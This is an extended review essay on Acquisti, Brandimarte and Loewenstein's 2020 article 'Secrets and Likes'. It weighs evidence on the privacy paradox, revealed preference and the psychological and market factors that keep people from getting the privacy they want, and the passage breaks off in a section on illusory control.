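# "Secrets and Likes": Acquisti, Brandimarte and Loewenstein on why people want privacy and rarely get it

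## The article and the puzzle it addresses

*Secrets and Likes* (2020), by Alessandro Acquisti, Laura Brandimarte and George Loewenstein, is a review article on consumer privacy from the *Journal of Consumer Psychology*. The authors hold that people care about their privacy online and do a good deal to protect it, but that nobody can reach the level of privacy they want, or even the level that would be best for them, by individual effort. Human psychology and the economics of collecting personal data both get in the way. The remaining option is public policy, which powerful interests oppose.

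Acquisti works on information technology and public policy at Carnegie Mellon University, where Loewenstein works on economics and psychology. Brandimarte studies management information systems at the University of Arizona. The journal published their paper in November 2020 as the target article of a Research Dialogue, in which other scholars respond in the same issue. *Privacy is a Concern* (Krishna, 2020) introduced the exchange, and three commentaries followed. *Identity-Based Motivation and the Logic of Conversations Obfuscate Loss of Online Privacy* (Oyserman and Schwarz, 2020) discusses why users overlook what they give away. *The Fertile Dark Matter of Privacy takes on the Dark Patterns* (Mulligan, Regan and King, 2020) discusses privacy's political strength, and *Circles of Privacy* (Jagadish, 2020) discusses how often people have no real choice about sharing. Acquisti, Brandimarte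 and Loewenstein then replied in a short piece that Brandimarte's curriculum vitae lists as "Reasons for both pessimism and optimism".

A second version of the article, Acquisti, Brandimarte and Loewenstein (2021), *The Drive for Privacy and the Difficulty of Achieving It*, came out on the Italian site Agenda Digitale the following August. It looks like an abridgement, since its reference list includes works that its text never cites. Quotations of the argument here are from the 2021 version.

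### The privacy paradox

The privacy paradox is the apparent gap between people's stated concern for privacy and their readiness to disclose personal data. Evidence of the stated concern came from surveys. Alan Westin, whose polls shaped the American privacy debate in the last century, sorted respondents into privacy fundamentalists, pragmatists and the unconcerned. Acquisti, Brandimarte and Loewenstein report in *Privacy and human behavior in the age of information*, a review published in *Science* in January 2015, that many people count as fundamentalists when asked directly.

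In 2001, Sarah Spiekermann, Jens Grossklags and Bettina Berendt ran one of the early tests of whether people's stated concern about privacy predicted their behaviour. They first used a survey to sort participants into categories of concern modelled on Westin's. The participants then shopped for discounted products with the help of a humanlike on-screen agent, which asked them increasingly sensitive questions. Few participants in any category showed much reluctance to answer.

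Writers on the subject usually credit the name to two later papers. Susan Barnes, in "A privacy paradox" (2006), contrasted adults who worry about invasions of privacy with teenagers who freely disclose personal information. *The Perfect Storm* (2018), a paper on privacy and internet-connected devices, notes that Barnes attributed the difference to adolescents' lack of awareness. A difference between two groups of people is not very paradoxical. Patricia Norberg, Daniel Horne and David Horne, in "The privacy paradox" (2007), compared what people intended to disclose with what the same people went on to disclose. Most later work uses the term in this second sense.

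Acquisti helped produce the founding evidence for the privacy paradox. He and Grossklags surveyed people who professed high concern about privacy, and almost 90% of them agreed to give their full name and address for a loyalty card, even when the data might become public, according to *The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer* (2026). With Ralph Gross, he surveyed Facebook users in 2006 and found that even those worried about privacy joined and shared freely. This work helped make the paradox famous, so *Secrets and Likes* is partly an argument about how others have interpreted the data.

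Acquisti and colleagues object to the view that privacy is dead. In 1999 Scott McNealy, then head of the computer company Sun Microsystems, declared that consumers "have zero privacy anyway", a line that Sujon (2018) places beside the broader claim that privacy no longer matters or has given way to openness. Eleven years later *The Guardian* reported Facebook's founder as saying that privacy was no longer a social norm. The paradox seems to support such statements, since people who complain about lost privacy and then hand over their data may not really mind losing it. Acquisti and colleagues answer that this confuses what people want with what they can get. A person may have little privacy because she does not want it or because she cannot get it, and an outside observer cannot tell which from her low level of privacy alone.

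Scholars disagree about whether the privacy paradox exists. *The iBuddy experience*, a study of a privacy simulation for secondary schools, cites a literature review by Spyros Kokolakis that found evidence on both sides. Part of the difficulty is that survey questions about privacy are broad, while a decision to post a photograph is narrow. A person can consistently care about privacy in general and find a particular disclosure worthwhile. Solove (2021) bases his argument in *The Myth of the Privacy Paradox* on this mismatch. He argues that studies of the paradox record decisions about particular risks in particular settings, and that these decisions do not show how much people value privacy in general.

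The 2015 review had already considered whether the paradox was purely an artefact of vague questions, and found that explanation not entirely satisfactory. It cited a study that matched specific worries with specific behaviour on social media. Among the participants most concerned about strangers easily learning their sexual orientation, political views and partner's name, 48% publicly revealed their sexual orientation, 47% their political views and 21% their partner's name. This does not show that their concern was insincere, since some may have misjudged who could see their profiles or thought the harm too remote to bother about. Similarly, *The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer*, which reports a more recent online field experiment, attributes the seemingly paradoxical decisions to people's uncertainty about the risks they run.

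### What choices reveal

Economists can resolve the paradox more simply by setting aside what people say and going by what they do. They assume that people's choices show what they value, an assumption called revealed preference. Suppose a woman installs a free navigation app that is worth five dollars a month to her, knowing that its maker will sell her location history. By this reasoning, keeping that history private must be worth less than five dollars a month to her, or she would not have installed the app.

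The same reasoning applies to whole markets. In the 2015 review's example, a search query is like a sale because the user gives up information about her interests and gets results in return. Technologies for sharing information have been enormously successful, and those for protecting it have not. By a revealed-preference argument, this would mean that people put a low value on privacy overall.

Acquisti and colleagues point out that if privacy choices express true preferences, and there are no externalities (effects on people outside the transaction), market outcomes maximise total welfare. The market would then already supply the right amount of privacy, and a rule restricting data collection would only stop people from making trades they prefer. Survey respondents who say they want more privacy would be overstating how much they want it.

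But the step from the app to the five dollars is valid only if several things are true. The woman has to know what the company does with her data and have some idea of the possible consequences. She has to weigh a convenience today against a possible harm next year without underweighting the harm. She also needs access to a comparable app without tracking, since otherwise her choice shows only that she prefers a tracked map to no map. And for the market as a whole to reach the right result, her decision must not make privacy harder for her neighbours to keep. Most of *Secrets and Likes* gives reasons to doubt one or another of these conditions.

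An experiment with gift cards shows how unsteady people's valuations of privacy can be. Researchers gave shoppers at a mall either a $10 card whose purchases nobody could trace to them or a $12 card linked to their name, and let them swap it for the other. Of those who started with the anonymous card, 52.1% kept it; of those who started with the traceable card, only 9.7% gave up two dollars to become anonymous. Judging by these choices, either about half the shoppers or about a tenth valued anonymity at two dollars or more, depending on which card they received first, and it is hard to say which figure is the true one. The result is not peculiar to privacy, since people also overvalue mugs and chocolate bars once they own them, and it does not prove that shoppers care deeply about privacy.

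A further difficulty arises even when people are perfectly rational. *The Empirical Implications of Privacy-Aware Choice* (2014), a theoretical paper, imagines a consumer called Alice who knows that an observer is watching what she picks. If she reads her favourite political blog, the observer learns that she prefers it to the others, and she may dislike that enough to read something else. Her choice depends on both her taste in blogs and her preferences about what the observer learns, but he sees only the choice. The paper proves that he can then infer nothing about which blogs she likes, even assuming that she always prefers revealing less and that her taste for privacy is separate from her taste in blogs. The theorem concerns people who know they are being observed and adjust to it, which is a poor description of much ordinary browsing. Still, it means that revealed preference works best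 on consumers who do not mind being watched.

### Privacy as a boundary that opens and closes

Acquisti and colleagues take their idea of privacy from Irwin Altman, an American social psychologist who wrote about personal space in the 1970s. An older, simpler notion treats privacy as concealment, and they name the jurist and economist Richard Posner as a representative of it. Under that notion, every disclosure is a loss of privacy, and someone who discloses all day evidently does not mind losing it.

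Altman thought of privacy as boundary regulation, the continual opening and closing of oneself to others. People lower their voices during an intimate conversation, leave the room to take a call, and draw the bedroom curtains. They also invite friends in and tell them secrets. In both cases they are seeking the right amount of contact for the moment. They do much of this with little conscious thought, which "Secrets and Likes" gives as one reason it goes unnoticed. Online, they do the same when they keep separate email accounts for work and home, reply privately to a group message, or turn off the camera during a conference call.

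Disclosure alone therefore cannot show that people are indifferent to privacy. A user who posts holiday pictures for forty friends and hides them from her employer is controlling who sees them, and counting the pictures would miss that. Martin (2020), in *Breaking the Privacy Paradox*, also found that consumers keep strong expectations of privacy after they have disclosed information to a firm.

Altman's theory counts both opening up and closing off as regulating privacy, so almost any behaviour fits it, and the claim that people care about privacy risks becoming true by definition. Supporting that claim requires a pattern of behaviour that indifference would not produce. The 2015 review describes a possible example, from a study that followed users of a social network over several years. Many of them revealed more to their friends over time but less to strangers. People who had stopped caring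 about privacy would have had no reason to treat the two audiences differently.

Altman also distinguished desired privacy, the amount people want, from achieved privacy, the amount they get. Achieved privacy can fall short of desired privacy, which feels like intrusion, or exceed it, which feels like loneliness. Acquisti and colleagues add desirable privacy, the amount that would be best for people, to address the objection that consumers may want more privacy than is good for them. For instance, a patient may want her medical records sealed, but researchers who pool such records can spot dangerous drug interactions. If consumers do want too much privacy, a shortfall between desired and achieved privacy would be no cause for alarm, and the market might be delivering about the right amount.

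Acquisti, Brandimarte and Loewenstein argue that people fall short of both, describing "not just desired, but also desirable privacy" as nearly unattainable. The claim about desirable privacy is much bolder than the one about desired privacy, and harder to test. Researchers can ask people what they want and check who is able to see their data, but they have no instrument for measuring what would be best. The discussion also moves between the welfare of consumers and that of society, so it is not always clear whose good is meant.

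### From the 2015 review to the 2020 argument

Much of the psychology in *Secrets and Likes* was already in the *Science* review, which the three authors had organized around three themes. The first was people's frequent uncertainty about what will happen to their data and how much they would mind. The second was context-dependence, a person's tendency to be alarmed about privacy in one setting and oblivious to it in another. In one online experiment, people admitted more, including incriminating things, on a casual-looking site with the banner "How Bad R U" than on a formal one that other respondents judged much safer. The third was malleability, meaning that anyone who understands these influences can use them, for example by choosing the default settings on a social network. *Privacy and Behavioral Economics*, a book chapter by the same authors, kept these three themes.

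The policy view also predates 2020. According to a Carnegie Mellon University summary, the 2015 review concluded that informing people of privacy risks is inadequate on its own, and that policy should seek a better balance of power between individuals and the governments and corporations that hold their data. That review examined whether individuals can manage their own privacy. "Secrets and Likes" instead begins with the evidence that people try to protect their privacy, and it adds a separate part on why firms collect so much data and why products that protect privacy struggle. It also goes through the alternatives to regulation and explains why each would disappoint.

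"Secrets and Likes" is in some tension with the 2015 review. If people are as unsure of their preferences as the review suggests, it is not obvious what "desired privacy" refers to, or how anyone could show that people are failing to get it. The likeliest way to reconcile the two is to separate a general drive for privacy from the price a person puts on particular data. Someone can steadily want control over who knows what about her without having a settled idea of whether her shopping history is worth two dollars. The 2015 review also assumes such a drive, describing privacy as a universal human need. But this reconciliation limits the 2020 argument. It can support the claim that people want more say over their data than they have, but it gives a legislator no way to determine how much more.

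Laid end to end, the argument of *Secrets and Likes* runs as follows:

1. People want privacy and act to get it.
2. Psychological hurdles separate what they choose from what they prefer, so their choices are a poor guide to how much privacy they want.
3. Market forces shrink the supply of privacy and raise the cost of holding out.
4. Remedies that depend on individuals, such as gentle prompts, property rights in data and protective software, cannot make up the difference.
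5. Comprehensive regulation is therefore needed.

The other claims depend on the first, because if people did not want privacy there would be no shortfall to explain. The second and third describe separate obstacles. If every available service tracked its users, even a rational consumer could not avoid being tracked. Private alternatives, however plentiful, would do little for consumers who never changed a default. The last step is the weakest logically, because the failure of other remedies does not show that regulation would succeed. In the abstract of the journal version, Acquisti, Brandimarte and Loewenstein also concede that powerful interests often block adequate intervention. The 2021 version leaves out the politics and ends with the call for rules, though its reference list still includes Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action*, the standard account of why small organised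 interests tend to beat large diffuse ones.

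## The evidence that people seek privacy, and the evidence against

In 2003 Acquisti and Jens Grossklags wrote that "very few individuals actually take any action to protect their personal information". Dienlin, Masur and Trepte, in *A longitudinal analysis of the privacy paradox*, quote the line as one of the first statements of the paradox. Seventeen years later Acquisti and colleagues argued that people protect their privacy continually, both online and offline. The two claims differ partly because the later article counts passwords, private replies and bedroom curtains as protection.

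### What people do to protect themselves

The article's broadest figure comes from a 2013 survey by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, in which 86% of respondents said they had taken steps online to remove or mask their digital footprints. Some had encrypted their email or used a virtual private network (VPN), which hides a user's traffic and location. Others had only cleared their cookies, the small files websites use to recognise a returning browser. Clearing cookies is weak evidence of a desire for privacy, because it takes little effort and people also do it to fix a website that isn't working. The figure also relies on respondents' own reports of what they did.

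Two company polls raise the same doubt. Instamotor, a used-car marketplace, found that 89% of its respondents had taken at least one step to protect their data, but hardly anyone had taken every step on the list, and only a small minority used VPNs. DuckDuckGo, which runs a search engine that does not track its users, found that many people had tried private browsing and that two-thirds of them overestimated how much it protected them. Both findings suit DuckDuckGo because it offers a more private product. Acquisti and colleagues use the two polls mainly to show that protecting privacy is difficult. The polls are better suited to that purpose, because a wrong answer about what private browsing does is stronger evidence that someone is confused than a ticked box is that they care about privacy.

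Records of what people did are more useful. By 2007, 72% of Americans had signed up to the National Do Not Call Registry, a federal list of people who do not want telemarketers to call them. Many probably wanted fewer interruptions, and someone who hates sales calls may not care whether a shop keeps her purchase history. Altman's theory, which the article uses, treats keeping callers out as regulating a boundary, so under that theory the registry counts as evidence that people seek privacy. It is weaker evidence about personal data, the subject of the article's policy argument.

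Jonathon Penney's 2016 study of Wikipedia found that US readers became less likely to open articles on sensitive subjects after Edward Snowden revealed secret American surveillance programmes in 2013. Those who stayed away may have feared investigation more than they valued privacy, although fear of being watched is a common reason for wanting privacy. They also had to forgo the articles to get that privacy.

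The best field evidence comes from Facebook, where Fred Stutzman, Ralph Gross and Acquisti followed members of the Carnegie Mellon University network for several years. In 2005, 86% of these users showed their date of birth publicly. The share fell every year and reached 22% in 2009. In late 2009 and early 2010, Facebook changed its interface, and information that many of them had tried to hide became public again. Anyone who saw only their 2010 profiles would have thought they didn't care about privacy, though nothing suggests they had changed their minds.

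Other things changed in those years too. Facebook opened to the general public in 2006, so many more people could see a "public" profile, and students grew up and began looking for jobs. Neither explanation weakens the article's argument much, because people who close a profile in case an employer reads it are guarding their privacy. A related comparison is weaker evidence. In 2005 almost nobody on the network had changed the default visibility settings, while a 2017 study of other Facebook users found that only about 7% had kept their default privacy settings. The authors acknowledge that the samples differ and that self-selection may explain some of the contrast.

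### Ten dollars or twelve

Earlier estimates of how much people value privacy varied widely. Estimates of what Americans would pay to be rid of telemarketers, for example, ran from a few cents to slightly more than $30. In *What is privacy worth?*, Acquisti, John and Loewenstein suspected that people place no stable value on privacy. They tested this with the gift-card experiment described earlier, which used a $10 anonymous card and a $12 trackable one.

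Research assistants stood outside two women's clothing stores in a Pittsburgh mall and offered female shoppers a gift card for completing a short decoy survey. When a shopper collected her card, she printed her name on a receipt and the assistant addressed her by name, which made the loss of anonymity more vivid. The assistants avoided words such as "privacy" and "tracked". The study included 349 women.

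| How the shopper met the choice | Share taking the $10 anonymous card |
|---|---|
| Holds the anonymous card, may swap it | 52.1% |
| Free choice, anonymous card described first | 42.2% |
| Free choice, trackable card described first | 26.7% |
| Holds the trackable card, may swap it | 9.7% |

A fifth group chose between a $12 anonymous card and a $10 trackable one, and 95.7% took the anonymous card, so the shoppers evidently understood the offer.

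In standard economic theory the four rows should match, because every woman chose between the same two outcomes, ten dollars with anonymity or twelve without. If she preferred the first, she should have kept the anonymous card when she had it and swapped for it when she did not. The top row measures willingness to accept, the payment a person requires to give up privacy she already has. The bottom row measures willingness to pay, the amount she will give up to obtain it. Suppose, for simplicity, that each shopper valued anonymity at either two dollars or nothing. The average value is then about $1.04 in the top row and 19 cents in the bottom row, a ratio of roughly five and a half. The two-dollar figure cancels out of this ratio, which compares the shares who chose anonymity, 52.1% and 9.7%. The average ratio for ordinary private goods is 2.92.

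The design has some weaknesses. The assistants rotated the conditions by the hour instead of assigning each woman separately, and they ran one of the two free-choice groups on a later weekend. The difference between those two groups is only marginally significant, but the contrast between the top and bottom rows is far too large for the schedule to explain.

In a follow-up survey, 240 people in hospital cafeterias considered hypothetical versions of the choice. Among those who imagined holding the anonymous card, 60.0% said they would keep it when the trackable card was worth $12, and 60.0% said so when it was worth $14. Further questions narrowed down each person's price, and the answers clustered at the low and high ends. The most common value was under 25 cents in three of the five conditions and above $11 in the other two.

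The experiment supports both of the paper's claims. About half the women in one group turned down money to keep a shopping record private, which indifferent people would not do. Yet the proportion choosing privacy differed fivefold depending on which card the women already held. Acquisti and colleagues add that most Americans believe their data is already exposed, which puts them in the position of the women with the trackable card. If so, their everyday behaviour will make them seem to place little value on privacy.

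The article's summary of the experiment overstates participants' preference for privacy. Acquisti and colleagues write that over 50% of participants refused the extra two dollars, but that is true only of the women who started with the anonymous card. Across the four groups, 65.9% chose the trackable card. A large cluster of people valued anonymity at almost nothing, which also counts against the article's claim that the desire for privacy is "virtually universal", at least for shopping records. All eight recorded purchases at Victoria's Secret, a lingerie chain, were made with trackable cards, although the researchers treat this as only suggestive.

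### Friends' addresses for a pizza

Athey, Catalini and Tucker (2017), in *The Digital Privacy Paradox*, studied a giveaway at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In autumn 2014 a student club offered every undergraduate $100 in Bitcoin, and 3,108 signed up for a digital wallet to hold it. The sign-up form asked them to list friends' email addresses. Half the students then saw a second request, which promised a pizza to share with the friends they named. Of these students, 5% gave only invalid addresses at the first request and 2.5% did so when offered pizza. Students who had expressed strong concern about privacy responded to the offer no differently from the rest.

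This result is easy to overstate. About 95% of the students had given at least one real address before anyone mentioned pizza, so the offer changed the behaviour of only two or three in a hundred. The addresses were already in MIT's directory, which the researchers used to check them, so the new information a student disclosed was who her friends were. The pizza offer also gave her a reason to name real friends, since they would be eating the pizza. The privacy questions were about tracking Bitcoin transactions, and a student could mind that a great deal without minding sharing her friends' addresses.

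The wallet choices are harder to reconcile with the view that people act on their privacy concerns. Students chose among four wallets, listed in random order. Some worked like banks and gave a company access to the user's transactions, while an open-source wallet called Electrum made government tracking more difficult. When a bank-like wallet was listed first, 78% of students chose it, compared with 65% when it was listed lower. Electrum's share was 12% when it was listed first and 8% otherwise. Students had already rated how much they minded tracking by their peers, the wallet company and the government, so their stated concerns bore directly on the choice, yet those who minded most chose like everyone else. Showing students a table of each wallet's strengths and weaknesses made little difference.

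However, difficulty rather than indifference seems to have stopped some students from protecting their privacy. When the form offered encryption as an extra step, 55% of students tried it, but only 49% of those completed it, and the rest fell back on the easier route.

In "Unwillingness to pay for privacy" (2012), Alastair Beresford, Dorothea Kübler and Sören Preibusch let participants buy a DVD from either of two online stores, one of which asked for more sensitive personal data. When the more intrusive store was one euro cheaper, almost every buyer chose it. That saving might outweigh a modest preference for privacy, but about half the buyers still chose the more intrusive store when the prices were the same.

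Athey and colleagues give two opposite readings of this kind of evidence. Small rewards and inconveniences may push people away from what they really want, in which case they need more protection than notice and consent gives them. Or people's choices may be close to what they want, and surveys may overstate their concern for privacy because they can express it without having to give anything up. If the second reading is right, legislators who rely on privacy surveys will burden firms to satisfy a preference that hardly exists.

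### Wants and opportunities

Acquisti and colleagues cite both papers and answer them as they answer the claim that privacy is dead, by arguing that critics confuse what people want with what they have the opportunity to get. That explanation fits the Facebook users, whose settings worked until the company changed the interface, and the students who gave up on encryption. It fits the DVD buyers much less well, because they could have bought from the more private store at the same price.

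The answer can also make the claim that people want privacy impossible to test, if hiding data is taken to show that someone wants privacy and revealing it to show only that she had no good chance to hide it. To test the claim, researchers have to establish what chances people had to protect their data before looking at how they behaved. They could offer two services alike in price, quality and popularity, say plainly which one collects less data, and make it easy to switch. If most people ignored the difference, even for data they had themselves called sensitive, the claim would be hard to defend.

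The equal-price DVD sale comes close to such a test, and its result counts against the article's argument. Perhaps the buyers never thought about the difference. In an experiment by Janice Tsai and co-authors, including Acquisti, participants who saw prominent privacy information paid moderately more to buy from merchants with better protection. Together, the two results suggest that people will act on privacy when someone draws their attention to it and will often forget it otherwise. This is a more modest claim than the article's view that people regulate their boundaries all day long.

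Tran, Reich and Yuan (2021), in *No to Facebook but Yes to Amazon*, a working paper from the Marketing Science Institute, suggest measuring opportunity separately, by how much companies in an industry differ in their privacy practices. An angry customer can go elsewhere if the companies differ, but is likely to feel helpless and stay if they are all alike. One privacy expert they interviewed had deleted Facebook but still used two Amazon smart speakers every day, believing that the devices were probably listening. This version of the argument could be proved wrong, because it predicts that customers with real alternatives will leave after a serious violation.

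The same paper blurs the message of "Secrets and Likes" when citing it. Tran and colleagues write that the paradox is "well-documented" but that its workings remain poorly understood, and they cite the article at the end of the sentence. The citation may support only the second claim, but readers could not tell from the sentence that the article disputes the usual conclusion from the paradox, that people do not really care about privacy.

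In *The Myth of the Privacy Paradox*, Daniel Solove describes two camps and disagrees with both. One treats behaviour as the best measure of how much people value privacy. The other, which is roughly where Acquisti, Brandimarte and Loewenstein stand, replies that biases and manipulation distort behaviour. Solove objects that people's choices concern particular risks in particular settings, so even undistorted choices would not show how much they value privacy in general. He also argues that removing the distortions would not help much, because even a perfectly rational person could not manage their data across so many companies. He too favours regulation that does not depend on individual choices, but his argument does not require people to be striving for privacy, so the DVD buyers' behaviour does not weaken it.

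### Whether concern predicts behaviour

Much recent research tests a narrower version of the privacy paradox, in which how much people worry about privacy is unrelated to how much they share. In a 2020 meta-analysis, Lu Yu and co-authors found that worry had no significant direct effect on sharing, and concluded that the paradox exists.

Dienlin and Sun (2021), in *Does the privacy paradox exist?*, found serious faults in the work of Yu and co-authors, who had treated a failure to detect an effect as evidence that there was none. Yu and co-authors had also considered only the direct effect of concern on disclosure, ignoring that concern can change what people intend to disclose and so what they do disclose. The overall correlation in their data was small but statistically significant (−0.063). They had also reported a poor fit for a statistical model that, by construction, must fit perfectly.

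Dienlin and Sun then asked whether the effect was large enough to matter, treating any correlation between −0.05 and 0.05 as negligible. A 2017 meta-analysis by Lemi Baruh and co-authors had put the correlation at −0.13, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.18 to −0.07, entirely outside the negligible range. The interval from Yu and co-authors overlapped that range, so Dienlin and Sun suspended judgement on this test. A second method favoured a small negative effect over no effect by about four to one. They call the question open and disclose that most of Dienlin's own studies had found evidence against the paradox.

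Even the larger correlation, −0.13, means that concern accounts for less than 2% of the variation in how much people share. Dienlin and colleagues calculate that a study needs 762 participants to have a 95% chance of detecting an effect that small, while the median study in the 2017 meta-analysis had 300. Some of the early findings of "no relation" may have come from samples that were too small to detect one.

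For their own study, they interviewed 1,403 people in Germany three times, six months apart. People who worried more than others shared slightly less, and people also shared slightly less than usual when they were more worried than usual. But a rise in concern did not predict less sharing six months later. *Transformative or not* (2021), on people who had experienced privacy violations, similarly concludes that such experiences contribute to concern but do not necessarily change behaviour.

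Newer work distinguishes between kinds of behaviour. *Taking Stock of Social Media Privacy*, a meta-analysis of 79 studies from 2016 to 2025 with 51,086 respondents, finds that trust is associated with using social networks and disclosing information on them, while concern is associated with targeted steps to protect privacy. In *Disentangling the Paradox of the Privacy Paradox on Social Media*, Wang, Dienlin and Metzger (2026) surveyed 1,398 American social media users, asking separately about privacy from other people and from institutions. In both cases, more worried respondents reported doing more to protect themselves. The researchers had expected cynicism about privacy to weaken this link, but it was stronger among cynical respondents, which counts against the idea that people do nothing because they have given up.

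Like Pew's, these surveys usually measure worry and behaviour with the same questionnaire, and people who describe themselves as worried may also like to describe themselves as careful. Experiments give less support for a link between worry and behaviour. Wang and colleagues cite one from 2019 in which participants with high privacy concerns were not motivated to protect themselves.

The meta-analyses give modest support to the claim that people act on their concern, but they cannot show whether anyone gets as much privacy as she wants, which the argument of "Secrets and Likes" also depends on. The correlations only compare people with one another, so if everyone shared twice as much as she wanted to, the most worried could still share the least, and concern would still correlate with sharing less.

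### An evolved drive

If the desire for privacy is close to universal, it may be part of human nature. In *An Evolutionary Approach to Privacy and Information-Management Psychology* (2026), Klitgaard and Fessler propose that people evolved to control what others learn about them because people chose whom to cooperate with based on reputation. In their first study, 425 Americans judged short scenarios in which one person learns another's medical information and sometimes passes it on. They rated eavesdropping as worse than overhearing by accident. They also objected when the listener told a third person, even if the patient had volunteered the information. In a second study, 120 people also judged it worse when the information was passed on.

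Both studies fit the article's view that disclosing something to one person does not mean giving up control over it. They may also help to explain careless behaviour online. Someone telling a secret in an office can see who is in earshot, but a website offers few such signs. Klitgaard and Fessler, building on later work by Acquisti and co-authors, describe this as a mismatch between an old psychology and a new environment, but they did not test it online. Because all their participants were American, they could not separate the effects of evolution from those of culture, and they call for the same research in other societies. The participants were also judging imaginary eavesdroppers, and that kind of disapproval is as easy to express as concern in a survey.

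## How psychology and platform design separate choices from preferences

People who want privacy can still make choices that give it away. To explain how, Acquisti and colleagues list nine psychological factors that influence what people disclose. They call such influences "non-normative" because sharing arguably has the same benefits and drawbacks with or without them.

| Factor | Effect on disclosure | How firms use it |
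|---|---|---|
| Information asymmetries | People cannot respond to risks they are unaware of | Collect and use more data than customers realise |
| Bounded rationality | Few people read privacy policies or could make sense of them | Bury the main points in legal language |
| Present bias | People accept lasting costs for a small benefit now | Offer small rewards for data |
| Intangibility | People give little weight to diffuse harms | Make it hard to connect a disclosure with its consequences |
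| Constructed preferences | People unsure of what they want keep the default | Set defaults that favour the firm |
| Illusory control | People share more when they have finer privacy settings | Provide finer settings to encourage sharing |
| Herding | People share more when they see others sharing | Fill feeds with other people's posts |
| Adaptation | People get used to gradual losses | Change data practices gradually |
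| The drive to share | People reveal private and even incriminating things | Prompt them, for example by recommending photographs to share |

Fixing one factor can make another worse. In a 2023 Pew survey cited in *The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer*, 67% of American adults said they understood little or nothing about what companies do with their data. Companies could reduce this information asymmetry by publishing every detail, but customers would have even more to read.

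Intangibility makes it hard to learn from experience. A shopper who pays more because a store has profiled her does not see what other customers pay, so she cannot tell that anything has happened, let alone which disclosure caused it. Constructed preferences are those people form at the moment of choice. Someone who has never considered what her location history is worth takes her cue from the default setting or, as in the gift-card experiment, from the card she already holds. People also take cues from what others do. In a 2012 study, Acquisti, Leslie John and Loewenstein found that people were more likely to admit to sensitive behaviour when they believed many others had admitted to it.

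Not all nine factors separate choices from preferences. Someone with a strong drive to share may enjoy sharing, in which case her posts show what she prefers. Adaptation is ambiguous too. People who no longer notice cameras may have given up, or may have learned that the cameras do them little harm. The list also gives no estimate of how much each factor matters, which makes it easy to explain almost any disclosure after the fact.

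In *Do Likes Buttons Increase Self-Disclosure?*, Tobias Dienlin cites the article and names five of the nine factors as reasons people's behaviour can be inconsistent with their privacy concerns, but adds that on average people act in their own interests and manage their privacy. Dienlin treats the factors as exceptions to a general pattern, whereas Acquisti and colleagues think they often prevent people from getting the privacy they want. Dienlin's experiment also suggests that some design features matter less than one might expect. For a week, 590 people in Germany used one of three versions of a discussion website, with like buttons, with like and dislike buttons, or with neither. The buttons made no difference to how much people communicated. However, the topic was terrorism, and like buttons may do more to encourage people to share holiday photographs than to discuss politics.

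### Present bias

Present bias is the tendency to give more weight to benefits and harms that arrive now than to those that arrive later. Suppose someone would get a benefit worth 5 now from disclosing her data and suffer a privacy harm of 8 later, and she multiplies anything in the future by 0.6. Today she compares 5 with 0.6 × 8 = 4.8 and discloses. If she had decided a month earlier, when both the benefit and the harm were in the future, she would have compared 0.6 × 5 = 3 with 4.8 and refused.

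When she plans ahead, the 0.6 applies to both the cost and the reward, so it doesn't affect her decision. She intends to refuse whenever the cost is greater than 5. On the day, she refuses only if 0.6 times the cost is greater than 5, or when the cost is above about 8.3. She therefore breaks her plan only when the cost is between 5 and about 8.3. Present bias can explain why people accept moderate privacy costs for small rewards, but a bias of this size cannot explain why someone would accept a cost she believes to be enormous.

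Acquisti proposed present bias as an explanation of online behaviour in 2004, but a rational person who is unsure of the risks can make the same pattern of choices. Ignacio Cofone, the legal scholar who wrote *The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer*, illustrates this with a choice between $100 now and $150 in a year, and then between $100 in three months and $150 in fifteen months. Many people would take the $100 in the first case and wait for the $150 in the second, which looks like giving in to temptation.

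But suppose someone thinks the firm promising the money is equally likely to be completely sound or to have a 50% chance of going bankrupt every three months. The $150 then has a 53% chance of arriving in a year, which makes it worth about $80 to her, so she prefers $100 now. If both payments are delayed by three months, the $100 is worth $75 and the $150 about $77, so she plans to wait for the $150. If the firm is still in business after three months, she has reason to think it is sound, and she keeps to her plan. A present-biased person would abandon the plan and take the $100.

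### Temptation or uncertainty

Cofone used this difference in an online experiment with 357 people. Someone who expects to be tempted should pay to commit herself early, as a dieter keeps biscuits out of the house, whereas someone unsure of the risks should pay to keep her options open until she knows more.

Participants chose between two Starbucks vouchers. One was worth $5 and kept their information private. The other was worth $7, but a promotional website would publish their name and favourite Starbucks drink. They could choose at once or wait a week for an email with more details about the website. The vouchers arrived at the same time either way. For one group, both vouchers were worth $1 less if they waited, and for another, both were worth $1 less if they chose at once.

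| Group | Private voucher at once | Public voucher at once | Waited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 25.2% | 52.9% | 21.8% |
| Waiting costs $1 | 20.3% | 65.3% | 14.4% |
| Deciding at once costs $1 | 10.0% | 29.2% | 60.8% |

Cofone gives most weight to the rise in the share of people who waited, from 21.8% to 60.8%, when deciding early cost a dollar. When waiting cost a dollar, the share who waited fell only slightly, and the fall was not statistically significant. Cofone concludes that people value flexibility more than commitment, and that they discount future privacy mainly because of uncertainty rather than temptation.

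A wish for the extra dollar could explain much of the rise. In the last group, waiting paid a dollar more whichever voucher a person wanted, so even someone with no interest in the website's details had a reason to wait. Cofone acknowledges that people who are unaware of their own temptation or uncertainty will "always prefer the larger payment". Waiting also had more room to rise than to fall, because only 21.8% of the control group waited and 78.2% decided at once. Relative to those figures, the penalty on waiting cut the share who waited by about a third, and the penalty on deciding early cut the share who decided at once by half.

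The choices of people who gave up money are better evidence of what participants valued. Only 17 of 118 people (14.4%) paid a dollar for the flexibility to decide later, and 12 of 120 (10%) paid a dollar to commit to the private voucher, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Another 35 of the 120 gave up a dollar to take the public voucher immediately, perhaps to avoid dealing with another email. In total, 47 of 120 people paid to decide at once, compared with 17 of 118 who paid to wait, so the results don't suggest a strong demand for flexibility.

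The experiment was also a weak test of temptation. Those who waited still chose before the vouchers arrived, so they never faced an immediate reward and had little reason to pay for protection against one. Cofone accepts that people may be tempted to use an app that then collects their data, which is closer to the everyday case Acquisti and colleagues have in mind. Uncertainty remains a plausible explanation, and Acquisti and colleagues already list it under information asymmetries, but the experiment does not show that it matters more than present bias.

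### When more control leads to more disclosure

The evidence for illusory control comes largely from the authors' own experiments. In *Misplaced Confidences* (2013), Brandimarte, Acquisti and Loewenstein compare privacy settings to seat belts, which save fewer lives than expected because drivers who wear them tend to drive more recklessly.

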